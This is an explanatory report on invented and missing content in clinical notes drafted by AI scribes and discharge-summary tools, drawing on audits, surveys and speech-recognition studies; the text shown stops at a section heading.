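# Invented and missing content in clinical notes drafted by AI

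## How an AI drafts a clinical note and who answers for it

A clinical note records what a clinician learned about a patient, what the clinician concluded and what should happen next. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, now draft many of these notes. An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note from the recording. Other tools use the records already in a patient's chart to draft a discharge summary, the document written at the end of a hospital stay. In both cases a clinician reads the draft, edits it as needed and signs it.

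The drafts can include things that never happened and omit things that did. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and found both kinds of error. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come next but was impossible by phone. The scribe still wrote a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. In another consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. A different scribe recorded the advice for that diagnosis but left out the diagnosis itself.

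AI documentation tools are already common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 survey that 73% of US hospitals use ambient documentation, 34% use AI to generate discharge summaries and 26% use it to summarise charts when a patient moves between care settings. A hospital counts towards these figures if it uses the tool anywhere. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of responding physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Two UK surveys of general practitioners (GPs), which recruited through different online panels, produced different estimates. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were current users in August 2025, while *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues,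 2026) found that 40% of 598 were in autumn 2025.

### What a note is for

According to *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026), notes guide handoffs between clinicians, decisions about continuing care, the coding of a visit and the medicolegal record. Coding means translating the visit into the standard codes used for billing. The doctor who sees the patient six months later, the coder and the lawyer usually have no other account of the visit. AI sometimes reads the notes too. In a survey by Richwine and colleagues, 45% of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart.

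Most notes have four parts. The history records what the patient reports, such as symptoms, their timing, medicines and allergies. The examination records what the clinician observed or measured. The assessment is the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, and the plan covers tests, treatment, advice and follow-up. Clinicians call this format SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, recording why the patient came in, what happened, which medicines changed and what the next doctor has to follow up.

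Readers judge how far to rely on a statement partly by the heading it appears under. A rash in the history is the patient's description, while a rash in the examination is something a clinician looked at, and a later doctor will treat it as an observed fact. So the telephone note made the patient's description look like a clinician's observation, even where the description was accurate. The missing gastroenteritis diagnosis causes a different problem. The plan is still there, but the next doctor cannot tell which illness it was meant for, and so has no diagnosis to reconsider if the patient fails to improve.

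### Commission errors and omissions

Invented and missing content are both defined by comparing the draft with its source, the material it was made from. The source is the recording or its transcript for a visit note, and the patient's chart for a discharge summary.

A commission error is any statement in the note that the source does not support. An addition has no basis in the source, like the examination that never took place. A wrong output records something in the source incorrectly. Fox and colleagues describe a clinician who allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, where the note listed 500 mg up to four times daily, half the maximum dose. In another of their cases, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied.

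An omission is clinically relevant content that is in the source but missing from the note. Most of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a medical record, so missing content counts as an omission only if somebody judges it relevant.

Some errors look like both an invention and an omission. In one medication list, ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Under the definitions above, this still counts as a single wrong output.

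Researchers often use the word "hallucination" for errors in these notes, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *For the record* (2026), a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, uses it for additions, meaning information that is absent from the source. Other studies use it for every commission error.

Comparing a note with its source is also different from comparing it with the truth. Suppose a doctor looks into a child's ear and says nothing. The recording doesn't include the finding, so a note without it has no omission as defined, even if the next doctor might want to know. If the scribe writes that the ear looked normal, that is an addition, even if it did.

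### From a recorded visit to a draft

O'Kane and colleagues, who work in dentistry at King's College London, divide the ambient scribe process into five steps: a microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into text, a language model drafts the note, the clinician reviews the draft, and the approved text goes into the health record. Content can be added or lost at any step.

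Some content is lost before the AI model writes anything. Findings that nobody says aloud are not recorded, and some patients have told researchers that they would censor themselves while a scribe was running. The product may then clean up the audio. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for health organisations that adopt scribes, lists questions to put to suppliers, including whether the product filters out background noise and whether it cuts interruptions, long silences or passages it treats as irrelevant. If something important is cut, later steps cannot recover it.

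Speech recognition produces a transcript with each utterance assigned to a speaker. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate. If the software substitutes S words, deletes D words and inserts I words in a passage of N spoken words, the rate is (S + D + I) / N. Professional human transcribers have a rate of around 6%. O'Kane and colleagues cite a test of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records in which the best commercial product reached 5.4% and an experimental one 3.7%.

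A low average error rate can hide serious mistakes because the formula gives every word the same weight. In that same test, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Those two wrong words would add only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate of a 500-word dictation, but they would ruin the treatment. Conversations are harder to transcribe than dictation. Accuracy falls when several people talk or the room is noisy, and software often mishears or drops small replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer to a question. Error rates have also been higher for Black patients than for white patients, and higher for non-native speakers of English than for native speakers.

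A substituted word roughly corresponds to a wrong output in the note, an inserted word to an addition and a deleted word to an omission, but there are easy exceptions. Deleting a single "not" produces a wrong output, since the patient now reports the symptom they denied, and clinicians have complained of scribes confusing "did" with "did not". Assigning an utterance to the wrong speaker can do similar harm even when every word is correct. Ekstrom lists this among the plausible ways for a scribe to mislead a diagnosis, but notes that the harm is not yet established. Mistakes from this step are also easy to miss in an audit that checks the note against the transcript, because a misheard dose will be the same in both. Finding it requires checking the recording.

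Next the language model turns the transcript into a note, using a sometimes customisable template that sets the headings and often the style. As well as copying, the model chooses what is relevant, which heading it goes under and how firmly to word it. NHS England's guidance distinguishes extractive products, which take their summary directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. Generating new text creates more opportunities for the note to include statements that nobody made.

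Both opening examples seem to come from this step. In the telephone consultation, the AI misclassified history as an examination. Fox and colleagues found a cluster of lost diagnoses like the one in the other example in only one of the three scribes. It occurred with both note templates they tried with that scribe, and they attributed it to the product's note format.

Some scribes also read the patient's existing record while drafting. The record can supply a name or date of birth that the recording lacks, but it can also bring old information into a note about today's visit, such as a medicine the patient has since stopped.

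O'Kane and colleagues report that, in one comparison of products, drafting a note for a 15-minute encounter took about a minute. Most of those products left the clinician to copy and paste the text into the record. NHS England warns that manual copying can introduce errors and that unconnected systems can put notes in the wrong patient's record. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 55% of current users had a scribe integrated into their computer system.

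The clinician can then edit the draft, deleting the invented examination, restoring the diagnosis and adding findings that nobody said aloud. The clinician can also leave the draft unchanged or introduce a new mistake. Sign-off, the approval that makes the draft part of the medical record, ends the process for the note, though the same recording may also have generated a referral letter or a letter to the patient. Products differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate, which makes sense for privacy, but once both are deleted, nobody can check the signed note against them.

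### From a hospital chart to a draft

A discharge summary draws on existing records, including daily notes from doctors and nurses, test results, scan reports, medication orders and letters from specialists. Because these can run to hundreds of pages, the software usually first selects some of them, for example by type or date, and passes them to a language model, which drafts the summary under set headings. A clinician edits the draft and signs it.

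Content can be lost most completely during selection, when software picks which parts of the chart the model receives. If the rule includes doctors' notes but not nursing notes, a fall that only a nurse recorded never reaches the model. This still counts as an omission, because the source is the whole chart, not just the selected part. The model then has to condense what it received, and a chart is harder to condense than a conversation because it records how the team's thinking changes. If the team suspects a blood clot on Monday and rules it out on Thursday, a summary that keeps Monday's entry but omits Thursday's contains an error, even though every word can be traced to the chart.

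Drafting from the chart doesn't involve speech recognition, but the chart has its own errors. Clinicians copy text forward from one day's note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. An old mistake can therefore appear many times, and a model that repeats it has not made a commission error, because the source supports the statement. The same is true of mistakes that an ambient scribe put into an earlier note and a clinician signed, since that note becomes source material for the next draft.

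### The clinician who signs

The clinician who writes a visit note was in the room, so they know whether an examination took place and what diagnosis the patient heard, and they can check the draft from memory while the visit is fresh. Checking a discharge summary may be much harder. Hospital teams change shifts and patients change wards, so the doctor who writes the summary may have met the patient only the day before, or may be covering for a colleague. To check anything that happened earlier in the stay, that doctor has to go back and read the chart, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

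Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that clinicians are becoming editors of notes they used to write, and that the two tasks make different demands. Writing a note forces the author to decide what matters and to justify it, whereas a fluent finished text is easy to accept. They point out that relying on a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer is competent at reviewing and that the review happens. Their paper is about training young doctors, and the teaching framework they propose is untested, but both conditions apply to anyone who signs a note.

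NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Derksen and colleagues report that in June 2025 it also wrote to GPs, telling them to stop using scribes that did not meet NHS standards and repeating that the individual user or the practice is liable. NHS organisations may be liable too, particularly where they owe the patient a duty of care that they cannot delegate, and NHS England's guidance advises them to limit their financial exposure through their contracts with suppliers.

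NHS England considers a scribe that summarises with generative AI likely to be a medical device, and it expects every supplier on its national registry to hold at least a Class 1 registration, the lowest-risk category. But suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England checks only that the entries are complete and doesn't endorse any of the products. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 38 of the 136 GPs who had stopped using a scribe cited medicolegal and liability issues as a reason, second only to a lack of support from their practice.

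## Additions: statements with no basis in the visit or the chart

A reviewer can tell an addition from a wrong output by looking for the source passage behind the statement, because an addition has none. Some unwelcome statements do have a source passage, which the scribe recorded correctly but nobody wanted in the note.

### Invented, garbled or just unwanted

The clearest errors involve medicine names. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe changed Cetraben, a moisturiser the clinician had prescribed, to cetirizine, an antihistamine. Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe at a cardiology clinic in Amsterdam replaced pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, with *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care. It also replaced nebivolol, a heart drug, with a statement that the patient reported no fun.

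Someone who reads only the note could mistake that last line for an invented complaint, because only the recording shows that somebody had named a drug. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a similarly ambiguous case. The patient had agreed to AI transcription and later found the drug use recorded in a medical letter, though she had never taken mushrooms. It's impossible to tell from the letter alone whether the software invented the claim or misheard something.

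Provincial health staff in Ontario tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations, and the province's auditor general published the results in May 2026, with fabricated content counted separately from incorrect drugs. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 fabricated information and added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, uses "hallucinations" only for the fabricated content, so these are additions. It also notes that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The figures count products that showed a fault, so they don't give an error rate per note.

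Wrong drug names also reach real records. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses.

Unwanted content is a separate problem from invented content. Meijer and de Jong find the drafted history too long-winded to scan, but they don't call it false. An auditor can easily count such text as an error or ignore it. When Fox and colleagues told an AI reviewer to reject any suspected error that was at all defensible, it and a second reviewer upheld only 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading. When Fox and colleagues asked instead whether a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected, the figure was 88.5%.

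A stock sentence such as "Risks and benefits discussed" is an addition if the clinician never discussed them, and otherwise only clutter. A draft can also turn irrelevant talk into an addition. After one patient described their cancer history to the Amsterdam cardiologists, the draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", as if the heart clinic had given that instruction.

### Blanks filled with specifics

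Most of the worked cases below come from Fox and colleagues, who work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools but not AI scribes. They searched each note 12 times for different faults, so one error can produce several findings. They estimate that their 618 confirmed findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The table shows the groups most relevant here.

| What the scribe did | Type | Findings | Consultations | Scribes affected |
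|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made up a name or sex | Addition | 93 | 34 | 3 of 3 |
| Replaced words such as "yesterday" with a date | Wrong output | 44 | 17 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrote history from a remote consultation as an examination | Addition | 42 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Recorded a planned test as done | Wrong output | 32 | 11 | 3 of 3 |
| Recorded counselling or questions that never happened | Addition | 20 | 8 | 2 of 3 |
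| Recorded a choice of treatments as prescriptions or orders | Wrong output | 14 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Recorded a retracted treatment as given | Unclassified | 11 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

The invented identities show how missing information can lead to an addition. Notes usually open with the patient's name, age and sex, but people rarely state their sex aloud and a recording may not catch the name. A language model that has learned this pattern can fill in plausible details for the missing ones. In one consultation where the name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. In another, a patient introduced himself as John Smith, and the note described him as a 32-year-old woman. One scribe described several patients as female from the first line of the note, although nobody had specified their sex.

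No scribe in the audit had access to a patient record. In a hospital or practice, a connected system would normally fill in the name and sex, so errors in those details should be less common. But the record can't fill every gap. Fox and colleagues found that the scribes invented details where they could have marked the information as unknown. They did not count how often a scribe did mark a gap, so the share of gaps filled with invented details is unknown.

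The most dangerous invented detail in the audit came from a consultation about chest pain. The clinician asked about allergies and the patient's answer was inaudible, but the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, and a later doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. An accurate draft would have left the allergy status open and prompted the clinician to ask again. In other consultations, the patient answered the allergy question audibly but the scribe left the answer out.

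AI also fills smaller gaps with invented details. In one note, it wrote that symptoms were disturbing the patient's sleep, though nobody had mentioned sleep in the consultation. Such details are hard to spot because they are so ordinary, and they can make a complaint look more serious than the patient described.

### Real words with a new status

In many errors, the note keeps words a person actually said but changes who said them, how certain the speaker was, or whether the event had happened yet.

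The physical-examination section in the note of the telephone consultation is an addition of this kind. Two of the three scribes recorded examinations for remote consultations, and Fox and colleagues reduce their 42 findings to about 13 distinct errors. They could not calculate a rate because the collection does not reliably label which consultations were remote. Scribes may make this error because a patient's account of a rash resembles a doctor's description of one, and the note template has a heading for examination findings.

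One case combines an addition with a wrong output. A patient reported a temperature of 37°C, taken at home. The scribe entered it among the vital signs, as if the clinic had measured it, and changed it to 13.7°C. The impossible number gives a reader reason to doubt the entry, but if the scribe had copied 37°C correctly, nothing in the note would have shown that the clinic took no temperature.

An AI scribe can also record a clinician's advice as a finding. In one consultation the clinician explained the warning signs of meningitis, which include a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. The scribe wrote that the clinician had seen such a rash, although the patient's rash did fade. The audit's AI reviewers did not count this as an error. An independent clinician who didn't know their verdict judged it a genuine failure and put it in the most serious category.

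An AI scribe can record a plan as a completed action. In one consultation, the clinician still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the scribe recorded it as performed in clinic that day. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the scribe listed both as prescribed. These are wrong outputs, since the source contains the plan and the note changes its status. Clinical shorthand may make this error more likely, because "ECG" on a line by itself doesn't show whether anyone has done it. A doctor who reads that the ECG took place will look for a result or assume that somebody else has seen it.

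The same change can happen in a discharge summary. If a chart contains a request for a scan and a note that the scan is pending, but no report, a summary that lists the scan among the patient's investigations is wrong, even though the chart mentions the scan several times.

The audit probably understates how often a plan or possibility was recorded as a fact. Its AI reviewers upheld only 4.5% of the suspected cases, the lowest share of any category they searched for. In two cases they rejected, a clinician's speculation and an ambiguous "yes" from the patient had become a confirmed list of current medicines. The independent clinician judged both to be errors. Both cases came from the same conversation, written up by two scribes, so they amount to one disagreement.

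### Steps that usually happen

Some additions describe a normal consultation step that did not take place. Fox and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The scribe recorded that the clinician had given this advice during the visit. Similarly, the blood tests and referrals added in the Ontario trials look like sensible next steps, but no doctor in the simulated conversations had proposed them.

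A statement about a routine step can matter legally. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, over a visit that July. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo says he learned from his medical notes that the clinic had recorded the appointment with Abridge, an ambient scribe. The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted false statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented".

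These are allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open when patients brought similar claims against two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. It also says that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission.

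If the complaint is right, the consent statement is an addition, though it may have come from a fixed sentence in a template rather than from a language model. Such a template would put the same false statement in the note for every visit where the clinician forgot to ask, and that statement would be the organisation's evidence that it had obeyed the law. A developer could fix this more easily than a model's occasional inventions, by inserting the sentence only when the recording contains the request for consent and the patient's answer.

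### Text that speech recognition invents

Speech recognition can introduce an addition before any language model drafts the note. Whisper, a free speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, encodes the sound and then uses a decoder, itself a kind of language model, to write the text. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the sound contains little or no speech, the decoder relies on what it has learned about likely text and produces a fluent sentence. The decoder has no symbol for silence, so it can only stop writing, which it does poorly.

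Koenecke and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 audio clips from a collection that includes speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer pauses.

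Later studies have tested Whisper on audio with no speech, where any text it produces is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Zolkepli, of the Malaysian company Scicom, got words from the same model on 61.9% of 42 near-silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), the rate ranged from 63.1% to 95.2% depending on the collection of noises. The rate also depends on the software used to run the model. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, doesn't offer the settings that Whisper's own code uses to filter out silence.

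Speech recognisers other than Whisper also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested some of them on recordings of noise and found invented text in 25% to 36% of files. The paper's own model invented text in 4.5%.

Speech recognisers also invent text while someone is speaking. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked any text from seven recognisers that matched no sound in the recording. Depending on the recogniser, 21.4% to 43.8% of clips had some invented text. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not everyday rates, but the clips do show what kind of text appears. On average, ten phrases made up 55% of each recogniser's inventions, and the common ones included "okay", "thank you", "yeah" and "yes".

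A stray "yes" matters little on an earnings call, but it matters more in a consultation, where the doctor asks many yes-or-no questions and the patient may answer with a nod. If the speech recogniser inserts "yes" into the pause after "Any chest pain?", the language model receives a symptom with nothing to indicate that it may be wrong. Long pauses are also normal in a visit, while the doctor listens to the patient's lungs, types or looks for a form.

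Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on recordings without speech. It wrote words on 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that people had spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech. It had learned to write less, so a scribe built on it would invent less text but leave out more of what was said. Zolkepli then added training recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learned when to write them as well as when not to. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

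None of these studies tested a commercial scribe. A product may remove silence before transcription or use a different recogniser, and outsiders often can't find out. Fox and colleagues could not get even a version number for the three scribes they audited. *Beyond WER* (2026) comes closer to clinical conditions by adding realistic noise to recordings and passing them through a recogniser and a language model that drafts the note. Errors that matter for safety could increase even when the transcript barely changed. This still doesn't show how many invented sentences end up in notes from ordinary visits.

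Counting them requires the recording, because an invented "yes", like a misheard dose, is the same in the transcript and the note.

### Hard cases

A date that an AI scribe correctly works out from the day of the visit shouldn't count as an error. The software legitimately knows that day, so the date has support in the source. A patient in the audit said the pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026. That was certainly wrong, since the recording came from a collection published in 2022, but the scribe had apparently counted back correctly from the day Fox and colleagues played it. In a real visit the same step would produce the right date. The companion paper to the audit, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), similarly tells reviewers to accept "today's visit" where the context makes the date obvious.

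Even a correctly calculated date is wrong if something else in the conversation contradicts it. One AI scribe turned "last December" into December 2025, which conflicted with the patient's stated age.

The ruling changes how many notes count as faulty. Counting everything, 31.3% of the notes in the audit had at least one confirmed error. The figure falls to 27.3% without the invented names and sexes, and to 24.8% without the resolved dates as well. The order of the scribes also changes. The one with the highest share of faulty notes drops from 42.3% to 30.3%, slightly below the next, which drops from 40.4% to 31.9%. The gap between the two is too small in either case to show that one is better.

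A clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately corrected this to a brace. Two scribes recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues could not place this error in any published category, because the clinician did say the words and the note didn't turn a "no" into a "yes". Under the definitions used here it is a wrong output, because the clinician decided on a brace and the note records that decision incorrectly. A reviewer who searches the transcript for "thumb spica" will find it and may approve the note.

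Deciding whether the spoken words were enough support hardly changes the total here. All 11 findings come from one consultation and represent about two distinct errors. If a reviewer accepted the words as support, at most three of the 565 notes would lose their only error, or about half a percentage point. But the case does add a kind of mistake that a test built from the existing categories might miss.

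Meijer and de Jong describe how a scribe with access to the patient's chart can turn a spoken "diuretic" into furosemide 20 mg once daily, the drug and dose on the patient's prescription. A reviewer who has only the recording would have to count the drug name and dose as additions. But the software drafted the note from both the recording and the chart, so the statement has support. It could still be wrong if the patient said during the visit that they had changed the dose.

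Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito, which sells documentation software, argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that many supposed inventions are ordinary clinical reasoning. They accept a statement if it repeats or paraphrases something said in the conversation, or if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the conversation. They count any other statement as a hallucination, including one that contradicts the conversation. On the same 100 consultations, an LLM judge that accepted only explicit statements put the hallucination rate at 35.2%, and one that also accepted inferences put it at 9.1%.

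Part of that difference is clearly right. A checker that flags "lisinopril" because the patient said "Zestril", the brand name, or "nausea without emesis" because the patient said "vomiting" rather than "emesis", is only flagging a change of wording. Judgements are harder to assess. In the paper's sample consultation, a man who takes ibuprofen every day has a burning pain in his stomach. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux disease.

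The doctor's words show that an ulcer was suspected, so they would support "suspected peptic ulcer". The note leaves out "suspected", even though the test result isn't in yet. Reflux has less support, because it fits the symptoms but nothing the doctor said or ordered points to it in particular. Vachhani and colleagues reply that a note without a diagnosis is incomplete, and that penalizing models for inference would train them to leave out useful reasoning. That is a fair concern about drafts, since the clinician can accept or delete a suggestion. But the assessment section records what the clinician concluded, and a later reader can't tell which conclusions came from the software. A diagnosis, test or referral that nobody voiced or clearly implied is therefore better counted as an addition, even if it is sensible.

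The paper's rules require the judge to reject any test that nobody mentioned, yet the paper treats an order for a diabetes blood test as a valid inference when the patient has classic symptoms. The Ontario testers counted unmentioned blood tests as fabrications. The judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient's vital signs were normal, although the printed conversation contains no vital signs.

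Two further details in the sample note are neither paraphrase nor clinical judgement. The note gives the patient's age as 54, but nobody states his age in the conversation. It also gives him a smoking history of 15 pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking). He said he had smoked for about fifteen years but never said how much, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. Neither detail appears in the paper's table of contested claims.

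## Omissions: what the visit or chart contained and the note leaves out

A reviewer checks a suspected addition by searching the source for a passage that supports it. When checking for omissions, the reviewer has no sentence in the note to start from, so they have to read the source, decide what belongs in the note and look for each item there.

### What a note ought to contain

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of 45 inpatient rehabilitation sessions with the notes the therapists wrote. The transcripts averaged 2,189 words and the notes 163, or about one-thirteenth as many. In ACI-Bench, a public collection of simulated doctor's visits, the notes are about two-fifths as long as the conversations. A short note has no omissions if it leaves out only what any therapist would leave out, even if a reviewer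 could list many missing facts from the transcript.

Someone still has to decide which facts mattered, and judgements differ. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two language models graded the importance of the same details and agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A rubric makes the grades more repeatable, but they still depend on what its writers think a note is for.

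Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement, as the audit by Fox and colleagues shows. Its AI reviewers, told to reject any suspected error if the note was defensible, upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of 1,284 suspected omissions. One of the two reviewing models then re-read 40 of the rejected omissions, many of which it had itself voted to reject. It attributed 42.5% of the rejections to the fact being immaterial and 22.5% to its not being required in that kind of note, and classed 7.5% as wrong. So the reviewers mostly accepted that the fact was missing but disputed whether it should have been there. A physician on the research team looked at ten of the rejections, gave a verdict on eight and agreed with all eight.

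When a draft is scored against a clinician's own note, the score depends on what that clinician wrote, and clinicians also leave out things that were said and add things that weren't. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the UK collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A draft scored against such a note can lose marks for omitting a finding the recording didn't capture, and get no credit for including a fact the clinician forgot.

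### Why content goes missing

The largest audit of why drafts omit facts comes from Amazon. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a published prompt to have a language model draft a note from the transcript of each of 3,000 real US primary-care visits. They compared each draft with the note in the patient's health record. A model then read the transcript and assigned a cause to every fact that was in the record but missing from the draft.

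| Cause | Share of missing facts | In the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the patient's chart, such as doses and past history | 32.9% | No |
| Seen or measured by the clinician but never spoken | 32.0% | No |
| In the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% | Yes |
| Implied, such as a vague reference to an earlier visit | 11.2% | In part |
| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |
| Said in everyday words where the record is specific, such as "labs" | 2.6% | In part |
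| Garbled by speech recognition | 0.8% | Yes |

The first two rows are not omissions by the definitions used here, because the source of a visit note is the recording. The next doctor lacks the information either way, but the remedy differs. A better language model can't recover a swollen ankle that nobody mentioned. The clinician can add it in seconds, and Cohen and colleagues built software that asks for such facts.

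The drafts contained only about 46% of the facts in the health-record notes. The same prompt recovered 87% on ACI-Bench, where the speakers say most of what ends up in the note. Combining the 46% with the table suggests that the model omitted roughly 8% of the facts in the health-record notes despite having access to them, while about 35% were never in the recording.

These shares are rough. A model assigned the causes, nobody relabelled the facts by hand, and Cohen and colleagues offer the percentages only as an indication of direction. The health-record notes include history pulled from the chart, which enlarges the first row. The model also had only the transcript, not the audio. If speech recognition lost a whole sentence, the fact would look like one that nobody had spoken, so the 0.8% is probably too low.

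### Seen but not said

Unspoken findings matter even more in rehabilitation, where therapists record how a patient walks, how far, and how much help they need to get from bed to chair. Hossain and colleagues split the therapists' notes into 862 claims and had five language models vote on whether the transcript supported each one. By majority vote, 475 of the claims (55%) had no support in the transcript.

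A camera can capture some of this. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested one on medication histories, in which a pharmacist goes through everything a patient takes. Ten pharmacists recorded simulated interviews through smart glasses, with the medicine packages in view, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a form. The form had fixed fields for each patient and each medicine, which set in advance what the record should contain. Across 100 test interviews and 2,160 fields, the software left out 358 items when it had only the audio and 10 when it also had the images.

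Most of the gain from video came from seeing the packaging. The software got the medicine's strength and form right 28% of the time with sound alone and 97% with video. It got the name right 80% of the time with sound alone and 98% with video. It got the reason the patient took the medicine, which people do say aloud, right 99% of the time either way. The improvement in strength and form ranged from 35 to 85 percentage points depending on the pharmacist, perhaps because some read more of the label aloud than others.

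Commission errors fell much less with video, from 52 to 36, and the difference could be due to chance. Those 36 made up most of the remaining errors and included nine wrong dates of birth and several confusions between combination medicines. The test conditions also favoured video, because the labels were new, the light was good, and real patients don't always bring their tablets. Menz and colleagues had tuned their prompts only on video recordings, so an audio-only scribe with prompts tuned for sound might have done better than theirs.

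### Said but not heard, or said too vaguely

Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of lost speech by using a language model to damage the ACI-Bench transcripts, one type of fault at a time, at a 20% rate. They then measured the share of the reference note's facts that appeared in the draft. That share was 86.7% with intact transcripts, 80.6% after the model replaced clinical terms with similar-sounding words, such as "livid" for "lipid", and 59.4% after it deleted clinically meaningful turns.

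Vague speech lowered recall almost as much as lost speech did. Recall fell to 66.4% when the alterations replaced explicit facts with phrases such as "same as last time", and to 66.5% when they put the doctor's words into lay language, such as "some bloodwork" for a lipid panel. Doctors and patients who have known each other for years often talk this way, and both know which tablet "the usual one" is. A scribe that has only this visit's conversation can't identify the tablet, so it must omit the detail or guess it.

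### Heard but left out

AI drafts sometimes omit facts that are clear in the transcript and that the clinician considered relevant. In the rehabilitation study, Hossain and colleagues looked separately at claims that a therapist had written down and the transcript supported. Of the three models they analysed this way, the best recovered 64% of these claims and the worst 45%.

In one consultation from Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription and nothing about allergies. A later prescriber would have to ask again, or might assume nobody had asked. Allergy and medication failures were the largest group in the audit, with 111 findings from 33 consultations and all three scribes, though some of the 111 are commission errors.

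Notes on 22 consultations, all written up by the same scribe, left out working diagnoses. One note, for example, omitted the diagnosis of gastroenteritis but kept the advice for it. These omissions accounted for 53 findings, or about 32 distinct errors.

A third group of omissions concerned work. One clinician told a patient who was a nurse not to go to work until the problem was sorted out, but the plan left this out. Two of the three scribes omitted advice about sick notes or staying off work, in eight consultations in total. Patients may later need this advice in the note as evidence for an employer.

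### No place in the template

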